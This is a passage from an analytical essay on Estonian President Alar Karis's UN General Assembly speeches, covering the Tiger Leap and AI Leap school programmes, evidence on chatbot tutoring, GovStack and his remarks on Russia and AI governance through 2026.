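Near the end of the address, Karis cited Estonia as proof that positive change is possible. He said freedom, suitable technology and openness to innovation were the best tools for finding lasting solutions. He added that free societies might sometimes need updates and "the latest plug-ins", but if properly maintained, they would not crash and freeze "like autocracies tend to do".

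The serious argument behind the joke is that people have to notice a fault before they can repair it, and a free press, independent courts and opposition parties all have reasons to point faults out. Voters can then replace a government without bringing down the state. In an autocracy, officials may hide bad news from a ruler who punishes those who deliver it, so mistakes build up. Estonians had seen the Soviet Union end this way. Their own government's open handling of faulty identity cards in 2017 is a small example of the democratic alternative.

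As a general claim, though, it is weak. The condition "if maintained properly" makes it hard to disprove, since anyone can say that a free society failed because people neglected it. Karis made no such allowance for autocracies, some of which last a long time, as in China, where the Communist Party has ruled since 1949. His own evidence also counts against the claim. A few minutes earlier he had cited a finding by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, that global freedom had declined for 18 years in a row. More than twice as many countries were losing rights as were gaining them. Many of those losses were gradual, with elections still taking place, which the image of a sudden crash does not capture.

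The comparison also makes maintenance look like a technical job. A software company decides what counts as a fault and sends out the update, but citizens in a democracy disagree about what is broken. A government that wants to weaken the courts may well call its plan a repair.

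## 2025 and 2026: AI in schools, digital tools for governments and the last address

On 24 September 2025 Karis gave technology more space than in any of his three earlier addresses. He discussed computers in Estonian schools, then AI in the same schools, and then software that Estonia helps other governments build. The passage names three specific projects, though it takes up a little over 200 of the address's approximately 1,800 words, less than half as many as he gave to Russia's war against Ukraine.

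Karis introduced the subject of AI by talking about education. He said that Estonia's schools rank high in international comparisons and that this had helped the country in digital governance, media freedom and innovation. Estonia did have the best results in Europe in mathematics and science in the 2022 round of PISA, the OECD's test of fifteen-year-olds. The link to media freedom is doubtful, since Singapore came top of the same test and restricts its press heavily.

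### The Tiger Leap and its date

Karis told the Assembly that in 1991 Estonia had decided to "radically integrate computers and internet" into its schools through a programme called Tiger Leap. President Lennart Meri actually announced the programme on television in February 1996, about five years after the date Karis gave. The idea came from Toomas Hendrik Ilves, then ambassador in Washington and later president, and Jaak Aaviksoo, the education minister. A foundation that began work in 1997 helped schools buy computers, connected them to the internet, trained teachers and paid for teaching software in Estonian.

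In 1991 Estonia had only just regained independence and had no internet connection until the following year. Karis also spoke of the world "34 years ago", so the mistake was more than a mistyped digit. He had been more accurate in Geneva two months earlier. Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) summarises his speech there, in which he described Estonia as newly independent in 1991 and placed the Tiger Leap in the 1990s. Somebody shortening that account for New York could easily have merged the two dates.

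The correct date, 1996, makes the story more useful to poorer countries because Estonia had a stable currency and working ministries by then. It did not equip its schools in the first months of statehood. Karis also said the programme had aimed to open a computer class in every school within a year, but the first national plan covered 1997 to 2000.

Karis called the Tiger Leap a cornerstone of Estonia's digital society. It probably made a generation comfortable with computers, and it showed parents and teachers that the state was serious. But most of the children who used the new computers were too young to have built X-Road in 2001. Adults had other reasons to go online, mainly because banks moved their customers to the internet early, and later because of the identity card.

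### How the AI Leap works

Karis then said that "Estonia is making a new Leap", referring to the AI Leap, a programme that had started in schools that month. He, the education ministry and a group of technology entrepreneurs had initiated it together and presented it in February 2025. A foundation created for the programme runs it under Ivo Visak, a former head teacher, and the state and private donors share the cost.

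The plan announced that February had two stages:

| Start | New participants | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Years 10 and 11 of upper secondary school | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| September 2026 | Vocational schools and the new year 10 | 38,000 | 2,000 |

These figures are for planned access and don't measure how many people use the tools regularly or learn anything from them. Estonia has about 1.3 million people, so the two stages together would cover most of its students aged 16 to 18.

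The foundation chose commercial products rather than building its own, mainly ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for schools and universities. Teachers have also had access to Google's Gemini. They started using the tools before their students did, and they meet in groups to work out how to use them in their own subjects. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to change the Estonian version so that it tends to answer a question about schoolwork with another question instead of just giving the solution.

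Karis presented the two programmes as the same decision to give Estonia's students and teachers the best tools available when a new technology arrives. The comparison holds for the teachers, who needed training in both cases, but less well for the students. In 1997 most schools had few computers or none, and many children had no other way to use one. In 2025 nearly every student had a phone, and surveys found that more than 90% of upper secondary students were already using chatbots. The AI Leap therefore has to change a habit that students formed without their teachers, which is harder to do and to measure than supplying schools with computers.

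### Learning with a chatbot

The main criticism of the programme is that students can let a chatbot do their thinking and hand in a good essay or proof without having practised anything. An experiment in a Turkish high school partly supports this. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics in one of three ways: with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, or with only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those with books, but did 17% worse in the exam that followed, which was taken without AI. Students given hints did far better than the book group in practice and about as well in the exam.

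The organisers of the AI Leap reply that most students already use AI, often to get homework done, so a school that ignores chatbots leaves them with the version that did harm in the Turkish experiment. Teachers can at least set tasks that a chatbot cannot complete alone, and show where its answers are wrong or biased. This is a good argument for teaching students about AI, but a weaker one for paying to give them more of it, because the hints in the Turkish experiment prevented the harm but did not raise exam results. The models have improved a great deal since then, and their tutoring may have too, but they also write better essays for students who want to avoid writing their own.

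Researchers at Tartu and Stanford are studying what the Estonian students learn. Figures on use will not show this, since the students in Turkey used the ordinary chatbot eagerly. A fair test needs a comparison with similar students who do not have the tools, but a national programme leaves few such students unless some schools start later than others.

A second objection is that the AI Leap makes schools dependent on their suppliers. Schools owned the equipment they got through the Tiger Leap, but the AI Leap gives them accounts with American companies, which can raise the price or change the product. Karis did not discuss this. He said the aim was to "keep comparative edge in education". That is a rather national ambition for a UN speech, although he had just promised to share Estonia's experience with other countries, including through the board of UNICEF.

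### AI and human rights

After discussing schools, Karis said that "AI must serve dignity, development, and human rights – not the other way around." This goes further than his 2024 wish that AI should serve humanity, because human rights are written down in treaties, and a government or a court can check a use of AI against them. Privacy is one of these rights. If a school lets a company train a product on its students' conversations, the students are serving the AI, which may be what Karis meant by "the other way around." OpenAI does not by default train its models on conversations in ChatGPT Edu.

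But he proposed no rule based on the principle, and the only measure he attached to it was teaching citizens to use AI "wisely and responsibly". Such skills protect people when they use AI themselves but are little help to someone whose benefit claim an agency's software has wrongly rejected. That person needs a reason for the decision and somewhere to appeal.

Other leaders who spoke that day asked for more than Karis did. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* lists their remarks on digital subjects. Latvia wanted governments to move quickly on regulations that would make AI safer without halting progress. Namibia called for a global standard to ensure that AI is transparent and fair and does not replace human judgement. Costa Rica named the governance of AI as one of three great challenges, along with nuclear weapons and the environmental crisis. Karis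 gave more detail than these three about what his own country was doing, but he was less specific about what countries should require of one another.

### GovStack

The third project was GovStack, which Karis described as a "digital public infrastructure toolbox" for governments. Estonia founded it in 2020 with Germany, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications) and the Digital Impact Alliance. Karis left out the Digital Impact Alliance, an organisation hosted by the United Nations Foundation.

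Governments often buy a complete new computer system for each service, so the health ministry and the pensions office identify people in different ways and cannot read each other's records. GovStack addresses this by dividing services into parts that nearly all of them need, such as identity, registration, payments, messaging, consent and data exchange. It calls these parts building blocks. For each block, experts write a public specification of what the software must do and how it must connect to the rest.

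Suppose a government wants to pay families after a flood. The identity block confirms who is applying, and the registration block takes the application. The service uses the data exchange block to check in the population register whether the family lives in the flooded district. The payments block then sends the money, and the messaging block sends the family a notice. When the same government later wants to issue fishing licences, it can reuse nearly all of this and only has to write the rules for the licence.

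GovStack mainly supplies specifications, training and a test environment where officials can try out a service before they buy anything. Karis called the framework open-source, which is true of the specifications, but a government can use either free software or a commercial product for a building block, as long as it meets the specification. X-Road is one program that can serve as the data exchange block. Djibouti, Kenya and Rwanda were among the first countries to work with the initiative.

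This was the most practical offer in any of the four addresses, because ministers could follow it up immediately. The design also guards against a common failure, in which a country cannot leave a supplier because nobody else can maintain its system. But if a country installs the software without a legal rule like Estonia's against collecting the same information twice, its ministries may keep maintaining their own files.

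### Russia without cyberattacks

Karis did not mention disinformation or cyberattacks by name in 2025, though he said much about Russia. He spoke of missiles, drones and gliding bombs, and of the deportation of Ukrainian children, whom he said Russia was "forcing" into indoctrination. He also told the Assembly that three Russian fighter planes had violated Estonian airspace a few days earlier. The planes, MiG-31s, had spent about twelve minutes in Estonian airspace over the Gulf of Finland on 19 September.

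Russia denied the incursion and said the aircraft had stayed over neutral waters. Karis did not mention the denial, though he could have used it as an example of the lies he had called a weapon in 2024. Most likely the incursion displaced disinformation in his speech because an armed aircraft is a more urgent matter for a small state than a false story. Cyberattacks were still a concern at the UN. *Rules-Based Order 'Best Defence' against Law of Strongest, Leaders Stress*, the United Nations' account of that day's speeches, lists them first among the emerging threats that leaders were struggling to manage.

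The Baltic Times reported before the week began that Karis would also join a separate Security Council debate on AI and stress a responsible, "people-oriented" approach to its use in peace and security. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the debate on 24 September, the day of Karis's address to the Assembly. Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, spoke for the United States and rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under central control.

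### The speeches in Geneva

Karis had gone into more detail in July, when the ITU held two large meetings side by side in Geneva. At one of them, WSIS+20, which reviewed the two decades since the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, he asked for transparency and a framework for AI. His September address included neither. A framework would commit governments to common rules, and transparency would let people find out when and how an AI system had affected them.

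The other meeting was the AI for Good summit, where he gave the opening address of a session on AI governance on 10 July. The ITU later printed the text in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Digital Watch reports that he said Estonian government institutions had some 200 applications of AI and 83% of citizens were satisfied with the state's online services. The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the applications do, since a program that transcribes meetings and one that picks out taxpayers for an audit each count as one but carry very different risks. Still, it shows that the Estonian state was by then a large user of AI itself, whereas in New York he spoke only of students, teachers and citizens as its users.

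### A seat on the Human Rights Council

Karis returned to digital matters at the end of the 2025 address, when he asked for votes for Estonia in the election to the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body, which has 47 members. He named three priorities for Estonia's term: children's rights, "safeguarding digital rights and reducing the digital divide", and media freedom. He did not define digital rights, but the term usually means that rights such as privacy and free expression also apply online.

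The Assembly elected Estonia on 14 October 2025 for a term from 2026 to 2028. Estonia had served once before, from 2013 to 2015. It had no rival for the seat, so the result is weak evidence of what other governments thought of the priorities.

The seat lets Estonia vote and propose resolutions in the Human Rights Council. The Council cannot force a state to obey its resolutions, but it can appoint investigators, and no permanent member of the Security Council has a veto there. In March 2022 it set up a commission of inquiry on Ukraine, which has examined the deportation of children. A month later the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Council. Estonia had complained for years that the Security Council was paralysed, and in the Human Rights Council a majority could at least put facts on record.

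### Estonia's part in the UN's dialogue on AI

By the time Karis returned to New York, Estonia also had a role in the UN's work on AI. The United Nations announced that the president of the General Assembly had appointed two ambassadors, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, to chair the 2026 round of the global dialogue on AI governance. The dialogue grew out of the Global Digital Compact, and the Assembly had scheduled its first session for July 2026 in Geneva. Chairs of such a meeting consult governments beforehand and shape the agenda, but they do not decide the outcome.

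Early in 2026, at the World Governments Summit, a yearly conference in Dubai, Karis called the appointment an honour and described the dialogue as an inclusive platform for states and others, according to Arab News' *Russia's aggression against Ukraine shows cyberspace as frontline of conflict*. He also returned to cyberattacks and warned of a world in which force and "malicious interpretations" win by stealth and come to seem reasonable to the public. The warning is close to what he told the Assembly about false narratives in 2022. It is therefore unlikely that he had lost interest in cyberattacks or false narratives when he left them out in 2025.

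### The last address

AI was far more prominent in the general debate of September 2026 than when Karis first spoke there. Six days before the debate opened, Guterres listed runaway AI first among three existential threats, ahead of the climate crisis and deepening inequality, as Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reported. On 22 September he used his own last address to the Assembly to urge leaders to regulate AI, according to Slodkowski's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). Many of them took up the subject, and the headline of a Xinhua report in China Daily, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), indicates what they generally said. New York University's Center on International Cooperation concluded in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) that AI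 had been "everywhere" that week.

Karis gave his address on the 23rd. He said that condemning Russia was not enough and that other countries had to force it to negotiate, using economic, diplomatic and political tools to make aggression more damaging for Russia. By his count, a permanent member of the Security Council had been waging the war for more than twelve years, since Russia annexed Crimea and occupied part of eastern Ukraine in 2014. He also argued that Russia was endangering food supplies around the world by attacking Ukraine's Black Sea ports, merchant ships, railways and alternative export routes. He had made a similar point in 2022 and 2023 to rebut the claim that sanctions were to blame.

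These remarks come from Ukrinform, a Ukrainian news agency whose readers care most about the war. Without the full text of the address, it is unclear whether Karis also spoke about AI, disinformation or Estonia's digital state. A lack of coverage is not good evidence that he did not, since his own office left his mention of AI out of its 2024 press release.
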